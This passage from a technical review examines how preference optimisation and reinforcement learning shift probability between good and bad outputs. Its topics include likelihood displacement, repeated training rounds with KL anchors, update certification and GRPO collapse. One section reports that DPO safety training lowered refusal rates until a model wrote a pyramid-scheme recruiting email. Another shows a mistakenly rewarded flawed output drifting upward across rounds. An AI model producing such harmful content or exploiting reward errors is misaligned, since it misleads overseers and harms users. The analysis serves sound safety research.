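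Other prompts in the dataset also influence where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, training on a preference pair for one prompt also pushes the model towards the preferred token on a second prompt whenever the two prompts' hidden vectors have a positive dot product. In their set of 1,000 prompts, every such product was positive. An answer that is good for one prompt can therefore gain probability on another where it is wrong. Something similar may explain why safety training sometimes makes models refuse harmless requests.

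### Measuring similarity before training

In a longer response, each token has its own hidden vector, and the similarity of these vectors matters as well. Razin and colleagues condense their theory for this case into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = (Σ h_good) · (Σ h_bad) − |Σ h_good|²

Each sum runs over the hidden vectors from which the model predicts that response's tokens. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts that the preferred one will lose more probability. The score simplifies the full formula, in which each product of two hidden vectors has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets all of these coefficients to 1, although only about 69% were positive in the models and datasets that the researchers checked.

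To test the score, they ranked preference pairs from general chat data and took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. They ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the groups with the lowest scores, preferred responses gained probability. Edit distance, which measures how much the text of two responses differs, did not predict the losses.

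The score depends on length. Nearly all hidden vectors in current models have positive dot products with each other (over 99% in Llama-3-8B), so a long rejected response raises the score even if its content is quite different. Suppose every token had the same hidden vector, of length 1. A 10-token preferred response and a 20-token rejected one would score 200 − 100 = 100. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 200 − 400 = −200. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-adjusted version to filter data.

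### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. They used 435 unsafe prompts, 85% for training. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties.

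Ties were common because both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. DPO therefore mostly pushed down one refusal in favour of another, much as it had pushed down "Never" in favour of "No".

After one pass through the data, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Llama's preferred and rejected responses were both short refusals that offered other help, but after training Llama wrote the email. The training data contained no incentive to be more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the result.

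The researchers then compared three remedies. The first added a supervised loss on the preferred responses. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The third replaced the data with responses from a variety of other models, pairing a refusal with a harmful answer every time. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses on the training data:

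| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on clearly different pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

The supervised loss stopped the refusal rate from falling. This is good evidence that a positive term helps, because the preference pairs and learning rate were the same as in the runs that failed. However, the best weight among 0.01, 0.1 and 1 was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

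Filtering raised the refusal rate by more than the supervised loss did, even though the preferred refusals lost a lot of probability under filtering and gained a lot of log-probability under the supervised loss. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. A refusal can be worded in many ways, so a model can fail the second test on the exact wording in its data and still become safer.

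The comparison may overstate the filter's benefit, because part of that benefit could come from training less. Five per cent of about 370 training prompts is 18 or 19, less than one batch of 32. With the single pass and batch size that the researchers describe, the filtered data would have provided only one update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. A random subset of the same size would make a fairer comparison.

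There is separate evidence that the choice of pairs matters. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of high-scoring pair alone reduced refusals about as much as training on the full dataset. Training on the clearly different pairs, at a lower learning rate, caused no such drop. A positive term and careful data selection address different parts of the problem, and a developer can use both.

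### How heavy the supervised term must be

If the outcome depends on the ratio between the supervised push and the push-down, the weight of the supervised term matters. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, even the best weight for chat training, 0.03, brought only a small gain. The Llama-3-8B model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 24.3% with DPO to 26.1%, while its unadjusted win rate stayed at 21.9%. The model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 56.3% of held-out pairs, up from 55.9%.

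The researchers tried no weight above 0.5 because at that weight the supervised loss was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. But the size of a loss does not show how large its gradient is. The DPO loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, so the unweighted supervised loss must have been about 1.4. That is a plausible average per token but far too small to be the total for a long answer, so the supervised loss was probably averaged over tokens.

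DPO, by contrast, acts on the total log-probability. The paper used β = 0.01 in a direct comparison with DPO. At that value, DPO initially pushes on the preferred answer with a strength of β/2, or 0.005. For a 300-token answer, a supervised loss averaged over tokens with a weight of 0.03 adds 0.0001 (0.03/300), which is 2% as much. A weight of 0.5 adds about a third as much. The supervised share grows later as the DPO push weakens.

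In the three-word example, the probability of "No" kept falling until the extra supervised push was four times as strong as DPO's own. The sweep therefore gives little evidence about whether a strong positive term can direct the removed probability, and it did not measure where that probability went. Its nominal weights also can't be compared directly with weights from papers that sum the supervised loss over all tokens.

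The paper's own method did better without any supervised term, raising the length-adjusted win rate to 28.8% and the share of correctly ranked pairs to 60.4% in the same comparison. DPO weakens its push once the trained model ranks a pair better than the reference model does, even if the trained model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. The new method treats the reference model as neutral on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, so the push stays strong for longer. For this kind of chat training, changing when the preference loss stopped pushing helped more than adding a light supervised term.

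### Steady good outputs and weaker skills elsewhere

A heavier positive term can keep the good outputs likely while other abilities decline. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports this in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, after training on questions about company filings. The training loss combined a DPO loss that used the average log-probability per token with a supervised loss on the preferred responses, weighted at 0.5. Training adjusted only 0.034% of the model's parameters.

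The training data contained 549 preference pairs. In 378 of them, the preferred response was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version without figures, dates or references. In the other 171, the model had to call a software tool, and the rejected response named the wrong tool.

The supervised term appeared to keep the preferred responses from becoming much less likely. Averaged over eight runs, their log-probability per token ended within about 0.05 of its starting value. At least 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from the rejected ones, which became hundreds to about a million times less likely per token, depending on the numerical precision of the measurement. However, in one of the measurements, the preferred responses' log-probability ended 0.028 lower per token, a drop of 5.6 over a 200-token response.

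The model then took three tests with 160 items each:

| Task | Training pairs for this task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in the correct answer's log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a passage | None | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 171 | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Choose one of five labels for a question | None | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

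Correct answers lost probability in all three tasks, so the model failed the third test of safety even though the preferred responses held steady. On the labelling task, some of the lost probability went to invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", which has the right format but is not one of the five options. Unusable labels peaked at 20% of answers in the middle of training and fell to 11% by the end, while valid but wrong labels rose to 26%. A monitor that checked only for gibberish would have missed most of these errors.

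Having training pairs for a task did not determine whether its accuracy held up. Fact extraction had no pairs and barely changed, while tool calls had 171 and got slightly worse. The paper suggests that the labelling task lost the most accuracy because its one-word answers were least like the long analyses that dominated the training data, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

Keeping the preferred responses steady was not enough to prevent damage. The results don't show which part of the loss function caused it, because the experiment had no run without the supervised term and none with supervision alone. Teaching the model to imitate long analyses may itself have harmed its ability to answer with a single label. Accuracy on the labelling task had already fallen by 8.6 points after 20 steps, when the gap between preferred and rejected responses was still small, so much of the early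 drop in accuracy may have little to do with extreme suppression of the rejected responses.

One result does favour the positive term, though it does not prove that supervision was the cause. On the extraction task, correct answers lost less probability in all eight runs than well-formed answers with one wrong detail. The training thus preserved the correct answer's advantage on a task it never covered, which helps explain why accuracy there held up.

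### Separating the upward and downward updates

Tracking probabilities during training reveals only the combined effect of the positive and push-down terms. Wang and colleagues separate them with endpoint probing, the method behind their test of squeezing. At each saved checkpoint, they compute

δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

where L_end is the ordinary supervised loss on the final model's answers to held-out prompts, and L is one part of the training loss. If δ is positive, a small update on that part alone would make the final answers more likely. Gradients add, so the scores for the two parts sum to the score for the whole loss. In checks on DPO and on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the scores matched the effect of actual single updates almost perfectly.

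In the three-word example, if training ended with the answer "Yes", the supervised part of the first DPO update would score −0.275 and the push-down part +2.175. These scores would mean that push-down moved the probability to "Yes" even though supervision worked against it. If training ended with "No", the supervised part would score +0.025 and the push-down part −0.125.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to DPO on general chat preferences, starting from a supervised Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. On new prompts from the same source as the training data, the positive updates accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, while the push-down updates did not clearly move it towards them. This is the best evidence that supervising good outputs can determine where probability goes, because the method measures each term's contribution while both are active.

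The results differed on prompts from another dataset with similar kinds of request. Early in training, the positive updates moved the model towards its final answers and the push-down updates moved it away. Later, each had the opposite effect. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the push-down updates also moved the model towards its final answers only in the later phase.

People use models mostly on prompts that are not in the training data, so the reversal weakens the case for relying on a positive term. The method measures only direction, so the reversal does not show that the final answers were bad. Wang and colleagues suggest that the late effect of push-down may even help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. They also modified existing methods to vary the strength of the push-down term during training, and the modified versions did better than the originals on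 preference training, reasoning and tool use.

In reinforcement learning experiments with PPO and GRPO, the push-down updates showed no consistent pull towards the models' final answers. The positive updates moved the models towards those answers, and the push-down updates partly offset them, which is consistent with the idea that penalties keep a model exploring alternatives. In the unlearning experiments, push-down alone had moved models steadily towards their final answers, so results from training only on bad examples may not carry over to training that also rewards good ones. Likelihood displacement can also occur under GRPO, so good answers may still lose probability in reinforcement learning.

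## What becomes of the guarantees when training is repeated

The guarantees described so far cover a single round of training, measured against a single reference model. Developers usually train in many rounds, each with new feedback. Across these rounds, a safeguard must both stop small changes from building up and keep earlier corrections in place. Most safeguards do only one of these, and some do neither.

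### Resetting the reference model

A developer who uses a KL anchor has to choose a reference model for each new round. One option is to reset the reference, so that each round measures change against the model it started from. If round t has reward r_t and the anchor has weight β, the round's optimum multiplies each output's probability by exp(r_t/β) and rescales. After T rounds the factors have multiplied together:

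π_T = π_0 · exp[(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T) / β], rescaled to sum to one

where π_0 is the original model. If every round has the same reward, T rounds at weight β have the same optimum as one round at weight β/T. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this equivalence. Ten rounds with an anchor of weight 1 are thus as loose as one round with an anchor of weight 0.1.

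Suppose a grader mistakenly gives a flawed output one extra unit of reward in every round. The output starts with a probability of one in 10,000, β is 1, and all other outputs have reward 0. The table gives reverse KL in nats.

| After round | Probability of the flawed output | KL from the previous model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.005 | 0.06 |
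| 8 | 23% | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.12 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 94% | 0.04 | 8.5 |

Each round moves the model by at most about 0.12 nats of KL divergence, and the first ten rounds add up to only 0.36 nats. But after round 10 the model is 5.7 nats from the original. The total can exceed the sum of the rounds because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. The per-round divergence then falls because little probability remains to move. A developer who tracked only the per-round divergence might conclude that training had stabilized.

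Repeated push-down is safer than repeated reward if the list of bad outputs never changes. The optimum then approaches the minimal targeted update, which deletes those outputs and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Using a new list each round is riskier. If each round deletes outputs that hold 10% of the current probability, every remaining output becomes 1.11 times as likely per round. A flaw that nobody flags then rises from 1% of responses to 2.9% after ten rounds and 8.2% after twenty.

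Developers reset the reference because keeping it fixed can stall training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the KL penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference, until it dominates the objective and suppresses the useful part of the gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, warns that resetting weakens the anchor to the base model's abilities. It recommends keeping the original reference and either raising the penalty's weight, β, or stopping training earlier.

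Resets are equivalent to a weaker anchor only if each round reaches its optimum, and the equivalence concerns the reward used in training. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, resets led to higher true reward than the equivalent weaker anchor did.

### Keeping the original reference

The alternative is to keep π_0 as the reference in every round. If the loss contains only the new feedback, the optimum of round t is

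π_t = π_0 · exp(r_t / β), rescaled

Earlier rewards do not appear in this formula. The model cannot drift far, but nothing in the formula preserves what the model learned before.

In the next example, X and Y are bad outputs. Round 1 applies a penalty of 2 to X, and round 2 applies the same penalty to Y, both at β = 1.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 3.3% | 12.1% |
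| After round 2, reference reset | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| After round 2, original reference | 21.9% | 1.5% |
| After round 2, original reference and both penalties | 3.7% | 1.8% |

If training is repeated with the original reference and only the new penalty, X ends up more likely than it was before any training. The anchor undoes the first correction because it penalises differences from the original model, and that correction is one of them. Less of the correction may be lost in practice, because training can stop before it reaches the optimum and the anchor does not act directly on prompts missing from its training text.

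The model therefore drifts if the reference is updated each round and forgets earlier corrections if the reference stays fixed. Replaying the old feedback prevents the forgetting, as the last row shows, but adding the flawed output's reward again in every round would bring back the drift from the first example. A developer can instead fit one reward model to all the feedback and use it with the original reference, so that repeated feedback does not keep raising the reward. The flawed output would then stay at 0.03%, however many rounds repeated the same mistake. Averaging the rewards also prevents drift, but it weakens each correction. With both penalties halved, X would settle at 9.1% and Y at 4.5%.

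*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trains on all the data gathered so far and treats the choice of reference model as a hyperparameter. A fixed reference keeps every round within the same KL limit around the initial model, while updating the reference each round amounts to maximising the reward without that limit. The paper recommends a fixed reference for preserving abilities outside the training task and an updated one for performance within it.

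### A moving anchor with a fixed destination

A moving anchor need not drift without limit if its destination stays fixed. In the anchored fine-tuning method of Wang and colleagues, the destination is a model s that has already had ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each round trains the current model p_t towards a mixture:

q_t = (1 − α) · p_t + α · s

The KL divergence from q_t to p_t is at most α times the divergence from s to p_t, so each round's target stays close to the current model. If training matches each target exactly, the share of the original model that remains after t rounds is (1 − α)^t. With α = 0.2, about 11% remains after ten rounds. Every output's probability stays between its values in the original model and in s, so a bystander's probability can't rise above the higher of the two.

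This guarantee depends on the quality of the destination s, since the model eventually becomes s. It also assumes that the destination is known in advance, but sequential feedback training introduces a new one each round. The destination from k rounds ago then has a weight of α(1 − α)^k in the current mixture. At α = 0.2, a destination from ten rounds ago has a weight of about 2%. A bad output that only this destination removed can gradually return as later destinations replace it.

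### How small changes add up

Total variation distance gives a way to add up changes across rounds. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, and it does obey the triangle inequality. Pinsker's inequality links it to KL divergence:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

A round that moves the model by 0.01 nats can change the probability of any event by at most 7.1 percentage points. After 14 such rounds, the bounds add up to 99 points. After 15, they add up to more than 100, so they no longer rule out any change in probability.

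The bound is only slightly pessimistic. Suppose every round uses a reverse-KL budget of 0.01 nats to make one event as likely as possible. An event that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 passes 50% in the twelfth round and reaches about 73% by the fifteenth. Ordinary training would rarely use its whole budget on one event, but a reward error that persists across rounds can keep pushing in the same direction.

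The bound depends on the square root of the KL, so cutting each round's KL limit to a quarter only doubles the number of rounds before the bound becomes useless. Directly limiting the divergence from the original model keeps the bound from growing with each round, but a fixed limit leaves less and less room for new corrections.

### Push-down limits that start again

Resetting the reference model also affects losses that use it to limit how far they push down bad responses. NPO, for example, pushes less as a bad response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. A reset makes the two probabilities equal again, so the push returns to full strength.

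In the earlier approximation with β = 1, NPO lowers a response's log-probability by about log(2t) in t steps of size 1. One run of 1,000 steps therefore lowers it by about 7.6, while ten rounds of 100 steps, with a reset before each, lower it by about 5.3 per round, or 53 in total. If the same response stays in the training data, the total fall is proportional to the number of rounds, much as it is to the number of steps under gradient ascent. DPO has a similar weakness, because a reset returns the measured gap between the preferred and rejected responses to zero.

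Unlikelihood training doesn't use a reference model, so a token that an earlier round made unlikely gets only a weak push in later ones. The gate in Gradient-Gated DPO also depends on the rejected response's current probability, so resetting the reference model does not reopen it. A limit on how far training pushes down bad outputs therefore lasts better over repeated rounds if it depends on their current probability rather than on the change since the last reset.

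### Supervised terms in sequence

A supervised term protects the good outputs only in its own round. Once the next round replaces the data, the loss no longer includes those outputs, and training on new ones can make the earlier ones less likely.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that the resulting loss can be permanent. They compare sequential training, in which a supervised stage follows a DPO stage, with minimising a weighted sum of the two losses. For some datasets, sequential training stays a fixed amount worse than the best weighted sum, however long both stages last. The proof needs only one preference pair, one supervised example and a model with a single parameter θ.

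The first prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. The second has a supervised response and an alternative. The features of these responses give

P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ/2))

P(supervised) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ/2))

These probabilities always add up to one, so raising one lowers the other, even though they belong to different prompts. The argument has three steps:

1. Starting from θ = 0, the DPO stage lowers θ. Its push weakens as the preferred response pulls further ahead of the rejected one.
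2. The supervised stage starts from the resulting low θ, where the supervised response is very unlikely and the upward push is strong.
3. At every step, the supervised stage pushes at least as hard as the DPO stage did at the same step. After equally many steps, it has undone all of the DPO stage's progress, so θ is at or above 0.

The table applies the proof's two losses in very small steps, with a total step size of 100 in each stage.

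| | Preferred response | Supervised response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After the DPO stage | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| After the supervised stage | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Best joint result with equal weights | 92% | 8% |

The DPO loss contains a reference model, but it offers no protection during the second stage, when that loss is no longer in use.

Fernando and colleagues also prove that alternating between the two losses avoids the permanent gap. At each step, their method picks one loss at random, with probabilities that match the desired weights. After T steps, the average shortfall from the best weighted sum is at most proportional to log T/√T, which shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a softmax model with fixed, bounded features, where both losses are convex, so it doesn't cover a full neural network.

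The first theorem shows only that sequential training can fail. The example makes the two objectives conflict, and a shorter second stage would undo less. Joint training finds the best compromise for the chosen weights, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The best joint result leaves the supervised response at 8%, which would fail the second test of safety if that response began at 50%. Joint training also requires the data from every round whose corrections the developer wants to keep.

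Changing the order of the stages does not solve the problem. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that reinforcement learning after supervised training raises the supervised loss, and that supervised training after reinforcement learning lowers the reward. The first result is easy to see when supervised training has reached its lowest possible loss, since any later change can only raise that loss or leave it the same.

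### Corrections that come only from failures

Even if the model forgets nothing, repeated training can settle on the wrong behavior because of how developers choose the corrections. A model usually receives feedback when something has gone wrong. As it improves, avoidable failures become rarer, but failures it can't prevent continue and make up a growing share of the training data.

*ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for a small model that advises a larger one. The larger model, the executor, carries out the task and stays frozen. After a failure, the adviser learns by self-distillation from a copy of itself that has seen feedback on what happened.

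Lemma 1 concerns a single update. It splits the update towards the teacher into a part that improves the executor's results and a remainder that can help or hurt. If the executor would behave the same way whatever the advice, the useful part is zero. The update still changes the adviser's parameters, which can alter its advice in other situations where the executor does respond to it.

The analysis of repeated updates uses an adviser with a single parameter θ. The adviser chooses advice 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and advice 2 otherwise. Advice 1 succeeds more often in sensitive situations, and the choice makes no difference in insensitive ones. Each type of failure has its own fixed teacher, whose preference for advice 1 has log-odds ℓ_S in sensitive situations and ℓ_I in insensitive ones. The analysis assumes that the insensitive teacher's preference for advice 1 is weaker, so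 ℓ_I < ℓ_S.

Let ω be the share of the corrections that come from insensitive situations. The average target is

μ = ω · ℓ_I + (1 − ω) · ℓ_S

Learning from corrections alone settles where θ = μ (Theorem 1). As θ rises, sensitive failures become less common, ω grows, and μ falls. The adviser therefore stops improving before it reaches the sensitive teacher's preference, wherever it starts.

Suppose sensitive and insensitive situations are equally common. In sensitive situations, advice 1 fails 10% of the time and advice 2 fails 50% of the time. In insensitive situations, both fail 30% of the time. The teacher for sensitive situations gives advice 1 a probability of 80%, and the teacher for insensitive situations favors neither.

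| Corrections kept | Final probability of advice 1 | Failures in sensitive situations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 24% |
| A random tenth of each type | 65% | 24% |
| All sensitive, a tenth of insensitive | 77% | 19% |

The best policy would always choose advice 1, but even perfect selection of corrections could not raise the probability of advice 1 above the sensitive teacher's 80%. Discarding corrections at random leaves the mixture unchanged, so it does not affect the final result.

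Theorem 2 adds reward learning, which pushes θ upwards because advice 1 succeeds more often. Keeping insensitive corrections less often than sensitive ones again raises the final success rate. This selection changes the mixture of corrections, which always helps in this model, and also means the adviser learns from corrections less often. Learning from them less often helps once θ is above the point where learning from all corrections would settle. Below that point, corrections still push θ upwards, so having fewer of them can slow early learning. With reward learning, even random discarding can improve the final result, because it weakens the corrections' downward pull on θ (Corollary 1).

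These results depend on the insensitive teacher having the weaker preference. If its preference were stronger, the growing share of insensitive corrections would help. The theorems also assume that the teachers stay fixed, whereas a self-distillation teacher usually changes with the model. They still show that a positive teacher can limit progress without giving any wrong answers, since a neutral teacher is enough. In practice, a developer can't directly observe which failures the advice could have prevented. AdviSD estimates this by measuring how much the advice changes the adviser's own prediction of the executor's response.

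### Certifying each update

Another way to limit accumulated damage is to test each new model before deploying it. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), the developer declares before training which kinds of input an update should affect. A changed decision on any other input counts as leakage. The test compares the old and new models on ordinary traffic, so it needs no labels, and it remains valid if the operator checks the results continuously and stops early.

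These certificates combine across updates more usefully than KL limits do. If a decision outside every declared region differs between the first and last models, at least one update must have changed it. After four updates with certified leakage of 5% each, changed decisions outside all the declared regions can make up at most 20% of all traffic, provided all four certificates are correct. These changes can be a larger share of the traffic outside those regions. The chance that at least one certificate is wrong also adds up over updates, so a long series needs a stricter confidence level for each one.

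The certificate is valid only if the test inputs are independent samples from the model's real traffic and nobody used them to train or select the update. It also covers only outputs that resemble decisions, such as a choice among options. In open-ended chat, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's responses, and no update could be certified. A model can also stay within a 5% limit on average leakage while making a harmful decision once in 10,000 inputs.

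Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, control the worst tested case instead of the average. Their anchors are individual past inputs that the developer keeps out of training. The method, Certified Anchor-Based Adaptation (CABA), works as follows:

1. Any training method produces a candidate update.
2. CABA forms several partial updates by moving different fractions of the way from the old parameters to the new ones.
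3. For each partial update, it measures the forward KL from the old model at every anchor and records the largest value.
4. It accepts the largest fraction whose worst value is within a budget ε. If no fraction passes, the old model stays in place.

This check guarantees only what happens at the anchors. Extending it to other inputs requires two assumptions. Every protected input must lie within a distance ρ of some anchor in the model's internal representation, and the divergence must change by at most L per unit of distance. The divergence at any protected input is then at most

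ε + L · ρ

With ε = 0.05, L = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.25 nats.

Coverage is the harder assumption to justify. Suppose a developer divides the protected inputs into 1,000 regions, each containing at least one in 10,000 of the inputs. The theorem then requires about 99,000 random anchors to cover all the regions with 95% confidence. Rarer hazards require more anchors, or deliberately chosen ones. Reusing the anchors also weakens the test, because each acceptance or rejection reveals something about them, even though training never uses them directly.

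Ariq and Shahid tested CABA on a linear classifier of smartphone motion data, not on a language model, and did not estimate L or ρ. With a budget of 0.05 nats, the gate cut average forgetting from 1.01 percentage points to zero, but final accuracy fell from 93.0% to 88.5%.

The guarantee also weakens over successive updates. At 0.05 nats per update, the summed total-variation bound for a single decision becomes useless in the seventh round. The bound fails sooner for sequences of decisions. With a limit of 0.001 nats per token, one update can change a 500-token response's average score by up to half the full range, and the bound is useless after a second update.

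Ariq and Shahid therefore recommend comparing each model with a stable reference as well as with its predecessor. A strict limit on how far a model may differ from the reference can block necessary corrections to the reference's harmful behaviour, so they call for explicit exceptions that a person must authorise.

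## What has been observed over repeated rounds of feedback

Few experiments follow a language model through many rounds of new feedback, so most of the evidence on the fourth test of safety comes from reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning step is like a small round of feedback that starts from the model the previous step produced. A run lasts hundreds of steps, so small side effects of pushing down bad outputs can build up. Other evidence comes from models that learn from conversations, go through several training stages, or are trained further after unlearning.

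### A single step of reinforcement learning

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how one GRPO update changes the log-probability of correct responses. They gave mathematics problems to three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, collected eight responses to each problem, and kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses. They reset the model to its original weights before the update for each problem.

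Correct responses often gained little probability, and in one model they lost probability on a significant share of problems. When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong responses and repeated the update, the gains for many problems were several times larger. They call the weak or negative gain lazy likelihood displacement.

Wrong responses to the affected problems tended to be nearly right. One problem asked how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong response listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its final set, so it answered eight instead of nine. Other wrong responses gave the right answer in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token in each of these responses equally, including the correct steps.

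The researchers' remedy estimates how much penalizing each token would lower the likelihood of correct responses, and reduces the penalty on the tokens that would lower it most. After full training of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the average score on five benchmarks was 41.9% with this remedy, 41.1% with GRPO and 39.8% with training on successes only. Training on successes only, which removes push-down, therefore gave the largest gains in likelihood for many problems but the lowest accuracy. The differences are small, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems. The likelihood measurements show only the direction of one step, because the researchers reset the weights each time.

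### Collapse in models that search

In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the same effect through whole training runs. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to answer factual questions with a search engine. Each model wrote a query, read the retrieved passages, and then searched again or answered. The reward depended only on the final answer. Training used fresh samples, clipping and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.

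Under GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward fell to zero. In the run that the researchers examined most closely, correct responses first stopped gaining probability, then slowly lost it between about steps 60 and 120. The reward kept rising through both phases, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had little warning. After step 120, correct responses lost probability quickly, the gradients grew sharply and training failed.

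The single-update test was also repeated at different points in training, using the first 50 training questions. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the usable questions, so the side effect had grown during training. As responses become less likely, each penalty produces a larger gradient, which lowers the probability of correct responses further. Sampling from the current model usually limits push-down because rare responses seldom appear in the samples. It gave little protection here because the model's outputs had become more random and its fresh samples contained more unlikely tokens.

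By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses opened with a search that returned the same documents as a correct response's search. When the queries are identical, GRPO's advantages do not penalise a good query more than they reward it. For example, if two of five responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. If all five start with the same query, the pushes on that query cancel. If one wrong response starts differently, the net push is +0.82. The paper's theorem points instead to interference between wrong and correct responses that have similar hidden vectors, with unlikely wrong responses having the most influence.

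The KL penalty was too weak to test the case for anchoring. With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of e^1000 at the anchored optimum.

The remedy was a positive term that penalises a fall in a token's log-probability, but only in responses that scored at least the group average, and only when the whole query or answer has become less likely. In the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, a weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while a weight of 0.2 prevented it. The remedy also stabilised the other three models. With it, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored an average of 0.480 on seven sets of questions, compared with 0.350 for GRPO's best checkpoint before it collapsed.

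This is good evidence that protecting good outputs can prevent failure over hundreds of steps. The term compares each response with the model that generated it, so its reference point moves with training. It protects the good output at each step but doesn't measure how far the model has moved from the original or which other outputs have become more likely.

### Choosing which penalties to weaken

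If shared content causes the interference, a selective penalty should help. In the final layer of a network, the effect of penalising one token on the log-probability of another depends on the similarity between their prediction errors and the similarity between their hidden vectors. For two different tokens in the same context, this gives the same rule as for squeezing.

*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hidden-vector part. For each problem, it finds the main directions in which the hidden vectors of correct responses vary. A token in a wrong response gets a reduced penalty if its vector lies mostly within those directions, and a larger one if much of it lies outside them. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The fourth column gives results for the method of Zhu and colleagues that trains mainly on failures and gives successes a low weight.

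| Model | No training | GRPO | Mainly failures | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1% | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

ResRL did best at every model size, though it led the failure-based method by only about one point in the smallest model. ResRL also adjusts rewards for length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the selective penalty.

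Weakening some penalties can make training collapse. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer multi-step questions with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They compared two clipping limits for penalised tokens. The stricter limit removed more of the updates on tokens whose probability had changed since sampling, most of which were unlikely. Training collapsed under the stricter limit, even though removing these updates should have made it safer.

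To find out why, they sorted updates by whether the sampled token's probability was above or below the sum of all tokens' squared probabilities, and by whether training rewarded or penalised it. They then trained the model on mathematics with one kind of update at a time:

| Update used | Randomness of outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward likely tokens | Falls | Stable, but soon stops improving |
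| Reward unlikely tokens | Rises | Collapses into random text |
| Penalise likely tokens | Rises | Collapses into random text |
| Penalise unlikely tokens | Falls | Often improves early, then collapses into repetitive or generic text |

Penalties on unlikely tokens cause squeezing, but when they are mixed with other updates, they also offset the randomness those updates create. Removing the penalties can leave that randomness unchecked, which complicates the case for gates that exempt unlikely outputs from the penalty, at least in reinforcement learning.

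The second row also shows a risk in positive training. In the earlier four-token example, rewarding C with a step of size 1 raises its probability from 10% to 30%. The added probability comes from A and B, which fall to 40% and 24%, while the bad token rises from 5.0% to 5.8%. Rewarding a good but unlikely token can therefore make an untargeted bad token more likely.

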